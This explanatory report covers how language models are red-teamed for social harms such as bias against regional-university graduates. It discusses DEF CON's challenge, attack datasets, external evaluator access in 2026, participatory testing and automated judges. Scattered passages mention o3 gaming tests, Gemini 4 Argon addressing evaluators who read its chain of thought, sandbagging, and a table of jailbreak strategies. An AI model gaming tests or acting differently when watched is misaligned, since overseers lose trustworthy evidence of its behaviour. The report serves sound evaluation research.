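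The autonomy results have a different problem, since their falling success rate reflects a change of subject as well as greater detail. At the broadest level, the harm was losing the ability to make decisions or control one's identity and output, which would cover a chatbot that limits people's career choices. At the next level it was copyright infringement, and at the most detailed level it was producing a long passage from the novel *Snow Crash*. None of the three kinds of harm was discrimination.

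A high success rate also doesn't mean the search was thorough. The experiment didn't measure how many different harms each brief uncovered, and DeepMind found in 2022 that an attacker can score very well by repeating one trick. Some of the experiment's opening attacks had little to do with the harm in the brief. One from the autonomy set asked for an explanation of climate change, and one from the copyright set asked for a coffee shop logo.

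The main limitation is that the attackers were AI models. One explanation the researchers offer is that a definition of harm may make a model refuse to write the attack, whereas a person may find the definition helpful. People also get bored, and they know things from their own lives that the brief leaves out. The researchers say that their simulations can't replace studies with human testers. Most of the evidence comes from models with downloadable weights, because the researchers had permission to attack only one company's closed models and the several other companies they asked didn't reply.

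### DEF CON: thousands of testers and a fixed list

The red-teaming event at DEF CON in August 2023 was much more open in who could take part than in what they could look for. Over two and a half days, 2,244 people tested eight models from companies including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. SeedAI, one of the organisers, flew in 220 students from 18 states. Each participant had 50 minutes at a time and chose from 21 challenges that the organisers had written beforehand.

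The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, give the wording of every challenge. Participants could try to make a model reveal a hidden credit card number, invent a mountain range, do a sum wrong or call one group of people less valuable than another. They submitted 6,384 conversations for grading, and judges accepted 2,702 as successful. The slides list the acceptance rate as 45%, but these totals give 42%. Friedler and colleagues say about half were accepted. They also report more than 1,000 submissions for each challenge, which is impossible if the total was 6,384.

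The acceptance rate is a poor guide to the models' safety, because some companies had supplied research models with little safety training and others had supplied complete systems with extra filters. The participants' choice of challenges is more interesting. The credit card challenge drew 2,350 conversations and the arithmetic one 1,668. The two challenges that required a comparison, one between English and another language and one between a majority and a minority group, together drew 605 of the 17,469 conversations, or 3.5%. This isn't surprising, because participants were competing for points and the three highest scorers each won a graphics card worth $4,500. A credit card number is quick to check, whereas showing unequal treatment takes at least two conversations and an argument.

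The challenges about social harm were also narrow. To succeed at "demographic stereotypes", a participant had to make the model state something false, such as that Elon Musk is Black because he is from Africa. A chatbot that suggests lower-status jobs to some graduates would have passed, because it makes no false statement. In five of the challenges about false information, the participant had to produce an error that could be confirmed using Wikipedia.

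Some participants thought that the event wasn't really red-teaming, and Friedler and colleagues concluded that the fixed list ruled out discovering "unknown unknowns". That conclusion is slightly too strong, because one challenge asked only for a harmful response, by any technique that wasn't on the handout. It drew 678 conversations, but it rewarded new ways of attacking a model, so participants had little reason to look for new kinds of harm.

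The openness still revealed a problem that wasn't on the list. Storchan and colleagues analysed the conversations for the organisers' later report, which is summarised in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024). They noticed that hackers often manipulated the models by doing what ordinary users do, such as sharing preferences and personal details. An ordinary user might therefore push a model toward a biased or false answer by accident. For example, somebody who tells the career-advice chatbot that she "only went to a small college" may get less ambitious advice as a result. The analysts could see this pattern because they had thousands of conversations from people who each approached the models in their own way.

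Opening up the testing brought in more people and more varied conversations, even though the list of challenges was fixed. It did much less to widen the range of harms they looked for, and participants mostly avoided the challenges that took patience. For the 2024 event, the organisers shifted the focus from one-off tricks to major flaws in a model, as a prizewinner explains in CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*.

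### What ready-made test sets favour

Many teams download a dataset of attack prompts instead of choosing harms from scratch, so they adopt the choices of whoever built it. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who build or reuse these datasets.

Obvious wrongdoing gets the most attention. One interviewee filled most of a dataset with requests for illegal suggestions, which seemed "most important and most straightforward", and included less fake news about celebrities. The datasets also mostly cover harms that fit into a single exchange. Of the 22 interviewees, 19 worked only with single prompts and replies, although longer conversations can draw out answers that a model refuses to give at first.

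When red-teamers reuse existing datasets, they keep testing for the same harms. Two interviewees took their harmful instructions from AdvBench, a popular set of 500, and with them its definition of harm. Another used BeaverTails, which sorts malicious questions into 14 categories, and found that most of the questions were about the same few acts, worded differently. Interviewees seldom questioned the categories they reused, though one discarded 100 copyright prompts because he disagreed with the labels.

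People who start from scratch have blind spots too. One team built a dataset of social stigmas by asking people and reading papers, then kept only the stigmas that seemed reasonable to the team and to people living in the United States. That filter could easily remove a stigma attached to provincial universities in Korea. None of the interviewees had worked on red-teaming with experts from outside computer science, and they rarely asked who in particular a harm would affect.

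An alternative is to collect real conversations and then sort them by type of harm. One interviewee did this and identified six types of risk, while another had fixed 22 categories before starting. Sorting afterwards can reveal harms that nobody predicted, but the results depend heavily on the judgment of whoever does the sorting.

Fifteen of the interviewees were PhD students and only three worked in industry, so the study is better evidence about public datasets than about companies' private tests. But companies can download the public datasets too. If the makers of the career-advice chatbot tested it on a thousand requests for illegal help, they would learn almost nothing about its advice to graduates. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues recommend starting from a particular community and its members' real conversations, and defining the risks with people who know the field.

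### Two briefs for the career-advice chatbot

A hurried team might write this:

> Test the career chatbot for bias. Try to make it say something offensive or discriminatory about people's education. Be creative! You have 45 minutes. Report any harmful responses.

Most testers would try to make the chatbot insult bad universities. It would decline, and the team would report finding no bias. Nobody would compare the advice it gave two graduates, because nothing in the brief suggests that the harm is a difference in the advice.

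A better brief is longer:

> We want to know whether the chatbot gives graduates of less prestigious universities worse advice than equally qualified graduates of famous ones. For each pair of conversations, pick a CV from the folder and make two versions that differ only in the university, using the attached list, which careers advisers and recent graduates in three countries drew up. Start a new conversation for each version. Behave like an ordinary job-seeker. In some pairs, paste in the CV and ask what to apply for. In others, mention your university in passing, or say you aren't sure you are good enough. Use the same words in both conversations for as long as you can, and send at least five messages. Write down the jobs the chatbot suggests, their usual pay and any discouraging remarks. Mark the pair as a possible failure if the chatbot leaves out better-paid or more senior jobs for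 one graduate, or discourages only that graduate, without giving a reason the user could check. An accurate warning about an employer's habits is not a failure. Repeat any suspicious pair three times, because replies vary by chance. You have two days. Spend the last half-day on anything else about the advice that bothers you, even if it is unrelated to universities.

This brief is narrow about the main harm, but the people who drew up the list of universities know the problem first-hand, and the last half-day is open. The brief defines failure, even though definitions were associated with lower success rates in the 2026 experiment, because a high success rate isn't the aim here and the testers are people who have to reach the same verdict on the same pair of conversations.

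Testing in pairs also takes longer. A tester who could try dozens of insults in two days may get through only twenty or thirty pairs. People will still disagree about some pairs, for instance when the chatbot suggests a better-paid job to one graduate and a more interesting one to the other.

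## Giving outsiders access before release

If the makers of the career-advice chatbot ask a dozen outside careers advisers to carry out the longer brief, the two sides first have to agree on terms. The company might give the advisers two days or six weeks, and a half-trained model or the finished product. It might also forbid them to tell anyone what they saw. Each choice affects which harms the advisers can find, and the more generous choices usually have some drawback for the company.

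### From informal pilots to embedded evaluators

Early outside testing was fairly loose. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, but later stressed in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* that it had not audited either model. It described the work as informal pilots or research collaborations, done under a non-disclosure agreement, and said they provided no meaningful oversight.

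Harrington and Vermeulen (2024), in *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, reviewed six developers with support from the Mozilla Foundation. They found documented cases of outsiders testing models before release only at OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection. The developers decided who got access, which let them favour research that matched their priorities or threatened their business less. Anthropic and Inflection brought in experts on risks they already worried about, particularly biosecurity. But Anthropic also used specialists in multilingual and multicultural red-teaming, and OpenAI had publicly recruited members for a standing Red Teaming Network.

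In July 2023 seven companies promised the White House that outside experts would help test their systems for major risks, including broader societal effects. Five companies also agreed that year to let the UK's AI Safety Institute test models before release, including for societal impacts. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta then released new models without giving the institute access. Developers reportedly feared setting a precedent for other countries, and they wanted to know how the tests worked and how long they would take. By August 2024 Google and Anthropic had allowed some tests. Since a government body had this much trouble getting access, a group of careers advisers would probably not have got much.

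In autumn 2026 a few organisations gained much deeper access. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to host embedded evaluators, external testers who work inside a company with access much like an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members use company equipment and have access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors.

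In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four partners: METR; Apollo Research, which tests models for deception; the nonprofit lab Transluce; and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also says the lab's access isn't comparable to an employee's.

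Microsoft had taken a different approach in July with its External Red Team Alliance. *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026) presents it as a worldwide security initiative in which the company works with universities, researchers and regional experts.

### Who gets in

Developers still choose their testers. Anthropic wants evaluators who know how to test the abilities of the most advanced models and how such tests can go wrong, for example when a model fakes good behaviour. It also wants them to be independent and to own no shares in the company they evaluate. These requirements are sensible for METR's work, but someone who has studied hiring discrimination for twenty years would probably lack the required expertise in model testing, even though she would be a better judge of the career-advice chatbot.

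Companies also have good reasons to screen people before giving them access to an unreleased model. In the Transluce pilot, OpenAI approves each member of staff and can check for security and confidentiality problems and conflicts of interest. But screening could also exclude critics, which would harm work on social harms. Harrington and Vermeulen point out that EU copyright law's definition of a research organisation may exclude groups that also do advocacy, and that researchers on social impact are more likely to work for such groups. A developer that adopted this definition would lose many of the people most likely to notice harm to a particular community.

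Money also limits who can take part. OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offers all its outside assessors payment or free use of its models, whatever they find, and that some decline. Transluce is taking no payment for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Declining payment protects a tester's independence, but few community groups could spare several people for six weeks without pay.

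Some critics doubt that even METR is independent enough. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Accountants with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also argues that METR is understaffed and that its authority lasts only as long as Anthropic allows.

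When Anthropic announced the terms a month later, it gave up any veto over METR's findings. It can still end the arrangement, because nobody requires it to have embedded evaluators. The company plans to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support such evaluators, including their funding and independence.

### How long they get

A shortage of time hampers testing for some harms much more than for others. A tester working from the longer brief gets through roughly twelve pairs of conversations a day. If the advisers want to compare 20 pairs of universities in five lines of work and three languages, they need 300 pairs of conversations. That would take one person 25 days, or five people a working week, not counting time to repeat any suspicious results. In two days, five people could cover the English third of the plan but would learn nothing about the other two languages.

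The best-known complaint about a short testing window concerns o3 and o4-mini, which OpenAI released in 2025. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reported that METR said it had less time to test them than it had for an earlier model, o1. METR expected that the models would have performed better if it had put more effort into testing them. OpenAI denied that it was compromising safety.

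METR still noticed that o3 tended to manipulate tests in its own favour. A hurried tester can find this kind of problem because one transcript of a model cheating is enough to show it. But a single transcript of the career-advice chatbot recommending an assistant's job can't show whether it treats two groups equally, so testers with little time may finish with a long list of striking failures and no idea whether the model has this problem.

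A longer window delays the release, possibly while a competitor is about to launch something similar, and gives news of the model more time to leak. The 2026 pilots are generous by comparison, giving Transluce six weeks and Apollo Research four months. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a large study of internal models, avoided the problem because it wasn't tied to a release. That approach works for studying a company's riskiest internal systems, but it wouldn't help the careers advisers, who want to know about a particular product before the public gets it.

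### An early version or the finished product

Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late for some of the worst risks. A company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and a badly behaved model could try to corrupt its successor's training in that time. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, which nobody can judge from the model alone.

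The reasons for early access are different when the harm is social. Nobody outside the company gets bad career advice from a model in training, so early access is less urgent. It is still useful because the company can change the training data at this stage. Once the model is finished, the company is more likely to patch the symptom.

Tests of early versions can also give misleading results, because the released product adds hidden instructions, filters and other software to the model, and some harms come from these additions. For example, an outsider with only the bare model couldn't have found Gemini's images of multiracial Nazi-era soldiers. Solaiman, whose levels of access describe how open a system is at release, spoke similarly in October 2026 about AI agents, which carry out tasks using other software. According to EconoTimes, she said that an evaluator who tests only the model may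 miss the effect of the software around it.

If a developer will offer only one version, testers looking for social harms should therefore ask for the finished product. Companies also share this version most readily. By default, OpenAI shares models that are ready or intended for the public, and it gives more access when a test needs it. For GPT-5, it gave outside organisations early checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. A developer that shares early versions risks outsiders reporting flaws it was about to fix, or revealing what it is building.

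### A chat window or something deeper

Testers can find many social harms with little access. A person typing into a chat window can find a racist picture and, with some patience, unequal advice. Testers who can send requests by program can compare the model's responses to thousands of CVs and detect a small but consistent gap. Granting this access uses some of the developer's computing power and makes it easier for someone to copy the model's behaviour by collecting its answers.

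Deeper access can help outsiders explain a result. OpenAI let several organisations read GPT-5's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, to check for deception and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). With the same access, the careers advisers could read the chatbot's reasoning. If they found that graduates of a certain university should "aim realistically", they would no longer have to guess why the chatbot left out the analyst posts.

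But a model may write its reasoning for the people testing it. When Apollo Research assessed Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026, the model at one point greeted the "evaluators reading my chain-of-thought". It misbehaved much less than earlier models, but it also remarked more often that it might be in a test, which made Apollo less confident in the improvement. A career-advice chatbot might likewise treat two graduates equally because their paired CVs look like a bias test. Realistic test conversations reduce this risk, and career advisers are well placed to write them.

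Testers may also need the safeguards switched off. OpenAI gave organisations testing GPT-5 for dangerous biology and cyberattacks versions with and without its safety measures. It has also given biology experts "helpful-only" models, which answer even harmful requests. For social harms, testers can use such a model to find prejudices that the safeguards hide and that might return when a user words a request differently. With the safeguards on, testers can find harms that the safeguards themselves cause. For example, a filter for sexual content might block a gay teenager's health question but let through a straight teenager's. Testers need both versions to tell whether a problem comes from the model or its safeguards.

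A model without safeguards is also especially dangerous if it is stolen from an outsider. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole one of its access keys in March and probed its systems in May, but failed to reach internal data. The stolen key worked only for public models, and METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive, but it considered both incidents near misses. Developers can reasonably cite such incidents when they refuse to lend out a model that will help with a bioweapon, but the incidents are a weaker reason to refuse careers advisers, who could do nearly all their work with the safeguards on.

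### What testers may say

OpenAI's 2025 post includes excerpts from its contracts with external testers. A tester may publish research only after OpenAI has reviewed and approved it in writing. The terms of the agreement and any output from an unreleased model are confidential. In one excerpt, the duty of confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets.

These terms make social harms harder to study, because testers often need a second opinion. If a model gives an odd answer about a medicine in Hausa, a tester may want to show it to a Hausa-speaking doctor, but the contract forbids this unless OpenAI agrees. A specialist in cyberattacks has less need for outside advice, because it is clear whether an attack works. Developers insist on secrecy because they fear leaks about what their models can do, but they could address most of that concern by letting testers share individual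 replies with named advisers who have signed the same agreement.

The contracts also make findings easier to publish if the tested version is public by the time the tester wants to publish. If testers find a harm in an earlier snapshot and the company then fixes it, the harm can stay secret because that snapshot never came out. Outsiders then have no way to learn which social harms the testing caught. The Transluce pilot has a similar rule. Transluce's staff will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they can't publish results about it.

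One important improvement in the 2026 agreements is that testers may describe the restrictions they work under. Transluce will report what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It controls its own report. OpenAI can ask it to remove non-public information, but the OpenAI Foundation board's safety committee will get the full version. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain its limits as an essential part of the agreement.

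A right to explain redactions is useful, but readers still can't check the redacted evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it removed these details because they could help rival developers move faster. METR listed the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know where the gaps are.

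Anthropic's reason would seldom apply to a social harm. A competitor would learn almost nothing about how to build a better model from two conversations in which a chatbot offers graduates different jobs. A developer that allows publication mainly risks embarrassment, and perhaps a lawsuit. Apollo Research says that OpenAI can't request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Such a rule would matter even more to the careers advisers.

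Developers also want time to act on a finding before the public hears of it. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that this time to act was among the seven principles OpenAI published for outside assessors in September. A delay is fair if it has a fixed end. Without one, a year's graduates could use the released chatbot while the company was still working on the fix and the finding was still private.

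### What the new access is for

The access that AI companies gave outsiders in 2026 is mostly for studying dangerous capabilities and alignment (whether a model pursues the aims its developers intended). OpenAI says its first assessments focus on "alignment and safeguards for models during training and internal use" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its study of catastrophic risks.

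| Developer | External tester | Access | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Six people with access similar to the company's own risk assessors | Risks involved in building Anthropic's models |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Six people for four months | Whether models try to subvert their alignment or the controls on them |
| OpenAI | Transluce | Six weeks with a handful of models | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating for reward |
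| OpenAI | METR | Records and checkpoints from one very large training run | Misaligned behaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | Analysis of the models' internal workings | Monitoring, debugging and alignment during training |
| Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | METR | The most capable internal models in early 2026, with their chains of thought | Catastrophic risks |

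These subjects don't include discrimination, stereotyping or worse service for speakers of some languages. Manipulation comes closest, since manipulating users is a social harm. Transluce also works on child safety, though not in this pilot. Apollo's assessment of Gemini 4 Argon covered deception, sabotage and the model's awareness of being tested.

OpenAI consults people who know about social harms. Its 2025 post mentions a network of physicians and an expert council on well-being that help guide its work on mental health, but lists them as advisory groups, separate from the outside assessors. An adviser can warn a company that lonely users may come to depend on a chatbot. But someone has to test a new model to find out whether it encourages this, and the public can rely on the findings only if the tester is allowed to publish them.

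Anthropic's talks with Hugging Face, where Solaiman is chief policy officer, might bring in more of this expertise, because Hugging Face has studied the social effects of AI for years. Microsoft's alliance looks even more promising, because a regional expert may recognise a local stereotype that a team in Seattle would miss. Its value will depend on what Microsoft asks these experts to look for, and because the initiative is part of the company's security work, Microsoft may well ask them mostly about security.

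The companies have a reasonable case for prioritising METR and giving it a desk in the office. Only someone with deep access can check whether a model in training is deceiving its developers, and few organisations have the skills to do it. Outsiders can look for stereotypes after release with an ordinary account. But that is a poor argument for giving careers advisers no access before release, because the chatbot will already be advising graduates by the time they can open an account.

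Public announcements may also understate what companies do. A developer could be paying dozens of sociologists to test its next model under confidentiality agreements, but outsiders could not check that work. The new programmes have reduced this problem much more for alignment than for social harms.

Embedding evaluators in a company would suit work on social harms rather well. An embedded evaluator could examine the company as well as its product, as Singh and colleagues wanted, and could ask the engineers what happened to a finding. The evaluator might not be free to publish the answer, though. Apollo, for example, can't publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Even so, an evaluator who learned that a team had shelved a finding about stereotypes could look for evidence in the company's records.

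The careers advisers would need only a few paid weeks with the nearly finished chatbot, a connection for running paired CVs through it, permission to discuss odd replies with colleagues, and the right to publish after a fixed delay. A company could grant all of this without revealing its training methods or giving them access to a model that has no safeguards.

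## Choosing the testers and the judges

Suppose the company agrees to these terms and, during the test, the chatbot tells a graduate of a little-known university, "Assistant roles would be a realistic place to start, and with your work ethic you'll soon prove yourself." A recruiter on the team finds this kind and sensible, but a careers adviser who went to a similar university and has heard such advice since she was eighteen finds it demeaning.

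They differ partly because they know different things. The adviser has often heard "realistic" used to mean "lower", so she notices the word. The recruiter may see nothing wrong until he reads the other half of the pair, in which the chatbot suggests analyst posts. They may also disagree about the rule. He may think a reply fails only if it insults somebody, while she thinks it also fails if it assumes somebody is inferior.

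Google's *STAR* asked its judges to give reasons, which makes such differences easier to study. Judges from the group under attack more often objected to indirect references and "positive" stereotypes. Other judges more often objected when the chatbot failed to challenge a user's prejudiced remark, and they seemed more willing to excuse a reply that contained a disclaimer. One judge defended a statement that most Hispanic people are Roman Catholic on the grounds that it was true. That is a fair defence of a single sentence, but a weaker one if a model brings up religion whenever a Spanish surname appears.

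A company therefore has to choose who attacks the model and who decides whether an attack worked. The same people often do both, but the evidence for involving affected people differs between the two jobs.

### Staff, experts and crowdworkers

Employees are the easiest testers to arrange. They know the system and can start early, but they tend to share its developers' assumptions. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who red-team generative AI or work closely with it. One said that testers who know how the developers trained a model look for bugs from that angle and become less creative.

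Domain experts may not know how people behave with a chatbot. Psychologists advising a company that was building a therapy chatbot suggested standard psychological questionnaires. The questionnaires were sound, but users were often confused or annoyed when a chatbot sent them, so the company shortened them.

Crowdworkers are cheaper and more numerous, and some will belong to the affected group. But they usually have little time and no stake in the product.

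Many of the testers Ren and colleagues interviewed had little contact with users. Red-teaming usually began after the product was finished, and sometimes just before its release. When asked whom the tests were meant to protect, the testers gave vague answers: people who believe things easily, teenagers, "only consumers". At one social media company, four people each watched for their own part of a keyword list and discussed nothing else. A government project gave an outside expert a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms, but such a list can't detect when a chatbot talks down to someone in polite language.

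Ren and colleagues conclude that subtle risks to vulnerable users stay invisible until after release. In one of their examples, a company found through a survey that older people who receive false information from an AI weather service are unlikely to trust it again. A tester could easily find the false forecast, but would have to ask older users to learn about the loss of trust.

The interviews are better evidence of the missing contact with users than of the resulting harms, because they include hardly any examples of a specific harm that someone suffered because of a missed test. Five of the 17 interviewees were university researchers and more than half had less than a year's experience, so the largest AI companies may do better.

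### Twenty testers from regional universities

In participatory red-teaming, people from the groups a harm would affect do the testing. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, tried this with a prejudice much like the one in the career-advice example. *Jibangdae* is a derogatory Korean word for universities outside the Seoul area. Graduates of these universities face prejudice in hiring and even in dating, and outsiders find it easy to justify because a degree seems to be earned purely by effort.

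The researchers advertised on two online forums, one for professionals and one for students, and warned that the work might involve offensive material. They excluded seven of the 117 people who showed interest because their answers to a questionnaire on trauma symptoms suggested the task might harm them. They also asked applicants about bad experiences with the stereotype. The 20 people they chose were aged 19 to 38. Fourteen were women, and many were still students.

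Each participant had a 20-minute lesson on AI bias and red-teaming, then spent 45 minutes attacking a chatbot of their choice, usually ChatGPT. The chatbots were already public, but a developer could use the same procedure before a release. Participants could use attack templates with examples about unrelated subjects. After each attempt, they saved the conversation, rated the harm and explained their rating. They then took a break with a breathing exercise and were interviewed.

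They made 82 attempts, and rated 52 as successful and 14 as too ambiguous to judge. Most of them struggled at first but improved quickly after their first success. Some attempts combined several strategies, so the numbers in the table add up to more than 82.

| Strategy | Attempts | Successes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving the chatbot a prejudiced character | 37 | 26 | A job interviewer who mocks a candidate with a regional accent |
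| Asking it to agree with a prejudiced claim | 25 | 17 | Students from regional universities drag down group presentations |
| Asking what society thinks | 16 | 7 | A "factual" summary of opinions on an anonymous forum |
| Describing a scene of discrimination | 11 | 9 | Relatives at a meal look down on a student's university |
| Making a conversation more heated | 9 | 9 | A request for swearing and more aggression |
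| Giving an innocent reason | 6 | 6 | A friend wants to prepare for insults she may hear |

Participants drew many attacks from their own lives. A private tutor had heard that parents in one area wanted only tutors from prestigious universities, so he asked ChatGPT to play such a parent talking to a friend after interviewing a tutor. Without being asked, ChatGPT added that the tutor looked shabby and lacked confidence. Other participants asked more about a point when a reply hurt in a familiar way.

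The most common harm, found 35 times, was an implicit assumption that regional universities were inferior. Participants also objected when a chatbot treated discrimination as unavoidable and advised them to overcome it by their own efforts. The career-advice chatbot's remark about work ethic is similar, and a tester looking for insults would probably not flag it.

These results show that affected people can find subtle harms, but not that they find more than others would. The participants judged their own attacks, and no outsiders tried the same task. *STAR* compared affected people with outsiders in the United States, using attacks that targeted people by race and gender. Members of the targeted group got the model to break the chosen rule in 26% of attempts and outsiders in 29%, a difference that could easily be chance. Most Americans know the common stereotypes about race and gender, so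 outsiders might do worse with a less familiar prejudice.

### What the testing did to them

Kim and colleagues gave the participants psychological questionnaires before and after the task. Distress and negative feelings rose sharply, by about one standard deviation. Participants also became more conscious of stigma and thought less well of their group's standing, although the second change was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049) and could be due to chance, given how many measures there were. Their individual self-esteem and positive feelings didn't change significantly.

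Five of the 20 reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. One had a pounding heart and began to accept the chatbot's remarks instead of disputing them. Another said "it feels like the whole world is speaking to me", because the chatbot had learned from what society at large had written. Testers doing this work are at particular risk of taking a model's prejudice as evidence of what other people secretly think.

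Failed attacks could also hurt the testers. One participant whose attacks all failed felt ashamed of having tried to make the chatbot say he was inferior. The researchers suggest also counting safe replies as achievements, which would make the task less grim and give developers examples of good answers.

The evidence for benefits comes from the interviews. Participants were proud of successful attacks and felt that they were protecting people like themselves. They also learned how easily a user can steer a chatbot. Most were willing to take part again, and 14 wanted more than 45 minutes. These accounts are encouraging, but participants may have described the project too favourably because they believed in it, had just spent two hours on it, and were answering its organisers.

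Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their study had no control group. They could have asked outsiders to attack the same stereotype, or the participants to attack a different one. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the distress came from reading insults about one's own group and how much came from 45 minutes of hard work with nasty text. The researchers also didn't check whether the distress lasted. They had screened out the people most at risk, so a company that skips the screening could see worse reactions.

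### Faith leaders and a nine-country exercise

Some people know a harm through both their work and their community. For *Red teaming with faith leaders*, Lutz and Weyl (2026) invited 11 Jewish, Christian and Muslim leaders from the Seattle area to test ChatGPT at Microsoft for a day. The leaders tried 738 prompts on GPT-5, which was already public. The organisers had suggested sorting users into benign and malicious, but the leaders thought many people have mixed motives. They tested situations they knew from their work, such as grief, family conflict and doubts about sexuality.

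ChatGPT offered to pray for a priest but refused to pray for a rabbi on the same testing team. It often accepted scriptures that the testers had made up, and it never referred the testers to a religious leader or community offline. A mufti praised its sources on child custody in Islamic law, so the religious leaders testing it weren't simply hostile.

Afterwards the researchers turned the workshop's prompts into 671 new ones, sent them to an older model, GPT-4o, and scored the replies with a standard Microsoft tool that checks for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Only 13% scored above zero. The tool flagged neither the reply to a user who planned to max out credit cards before the rapture nor the reply to one who heard Jesus's voice and whom others thought mentally ill. Lutz and Weyl then wrote scoring rules based on the leaders' concerns and found that only 22.7% of the replies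 directed the user to human help. The automated test cost less than $30, so a community group could afford a similar one.

These rules need more checking, since only one researcher compared them with a sample of replies. They also reflect a view of good religious guidance that some believers would reject. For example, a woman who has left an abusive congregation might not want a chatbot to refer her to clergy.

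The Singapore exercise on cultural stereotypes was much larger. According to IMDA's *Red Teaming Challenge* (2025), 54 experts in fields such as culture and languages from China, India, Indonesia, Japan, Malaysia, Singapore, South Korea, Thailand and Vietnam took part in person. IMDA also recruited more than 300 people online. Campaign Asia reported that the experts produced 1,335 successful attacks, and that reviewers confirmed 1,887 (61%) of the 3,104 attacks the online testers submitted.

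A single prompt produced the bias in 86.1% of the cases where bias was found. The exercise was about everyday use, so testers had little reason to try anything elaborate. Still, if one ordinary question produces a stereotype, skill at attacking models matters less than the ability to recognise the stereotype in Thai or Vietnamese. Nobody compared these testers with a company's own staff, so it is unknown how many of these cases the staff would have missed.

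IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes the organisers' second exercise, which had more than 80 participants from 14 countries and covered data leakage instead of stereotypes. It is easier to agree on what counts as a data leak than on what counts as a stereotype.

### Choosing judges from the affected group

There is better evidence for involving affected people as judges. For *STAR*, 225 testers had 8,360 conversations with a Google model in January 2024, and 286 people judged the results. If a conversation targeted a racial or gender group, the judges normally belonged to that group. Medical professionals judged medical answers. The researchers also gave some of the conversations about demographic groups to judges outside those groups, to see whether their judgments differed.

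Members of the targeted group were somewhat more likely than outsiders to think the model had broken the rule. They thought it definitely or probably had in 45% of conversations. For outsiders, the paper's text gives 30%, but its tables give 38% or 39%, so the gap was probably six or seven points. For hate speech alone, the gap was about nine points. For stereotypes it was only three, which could be due to chance.

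This seems to count against the idea that lived experience matters most with subtle harms, because stereotypes are often subtler than hate speech. But the two groups may have noticed different things even though their totals were similar. If members object to backhanded compliments and outsiders to missing rebuttals, both groups could flag 40% of the conversations without flagging the same ones.

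Matching also depends on whom a company can recruit. *STAR* had trouble recruiting enough non-binary people, Asian men and Hispanic men, so testers made fewer attacks aimed at those groups. A developer that relies on matching may mainly protect the groups that are easiest to recruit.

The project's other idea was arbitration. Two judges rated each conversation on a four-point scale and explained their ratings. If they were at least two points apart, a third judge, the arbitrator, read the conversation and both explanations, then added a rating and an explanation. The researchers kept all three judges' ratings and explanations. Arbitrators usually accepted part of each judge's argument.

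In one case, a user asked for controversial women and the chatbot named only conservatives. The arbitrator decided this was a coincidence after failing to think of anyone equally controversial who wasn't conservative. Another arbitrator could easily have thought of someone. An arbitrator's outlook still affects the verdict, but a written reason lets readers see how and question it, which they couldn't do with only a score of 2.

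### When a program keeps the score

A program that scores replies also needs a definition of success. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 papers and found that only five had developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. Many of the others took their definition from earlier work or relied on the one built into the scoring program.

To see how much the choice of judge matters, the researchers ran the same automated attack on two older Meta models, Llama 2 and Llama 3, and had eight common automated judges score the same 1,040 replies. The attack success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the judge and the model. All eight judges agreed on 928 replies, nearly all of which were failed attacks. They disagreed on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 replies that a human reader considered harmful.

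One judge rated the harm in the models' responses from 1 to 5. For the same responses, the attack success rate was 4.6% if a score of 3 or more counted as a success and 1.3% if only a 5 did.

The choice of judge could even change which model looked safer:

| Judge | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human reader | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 3.5% | 7.7% |

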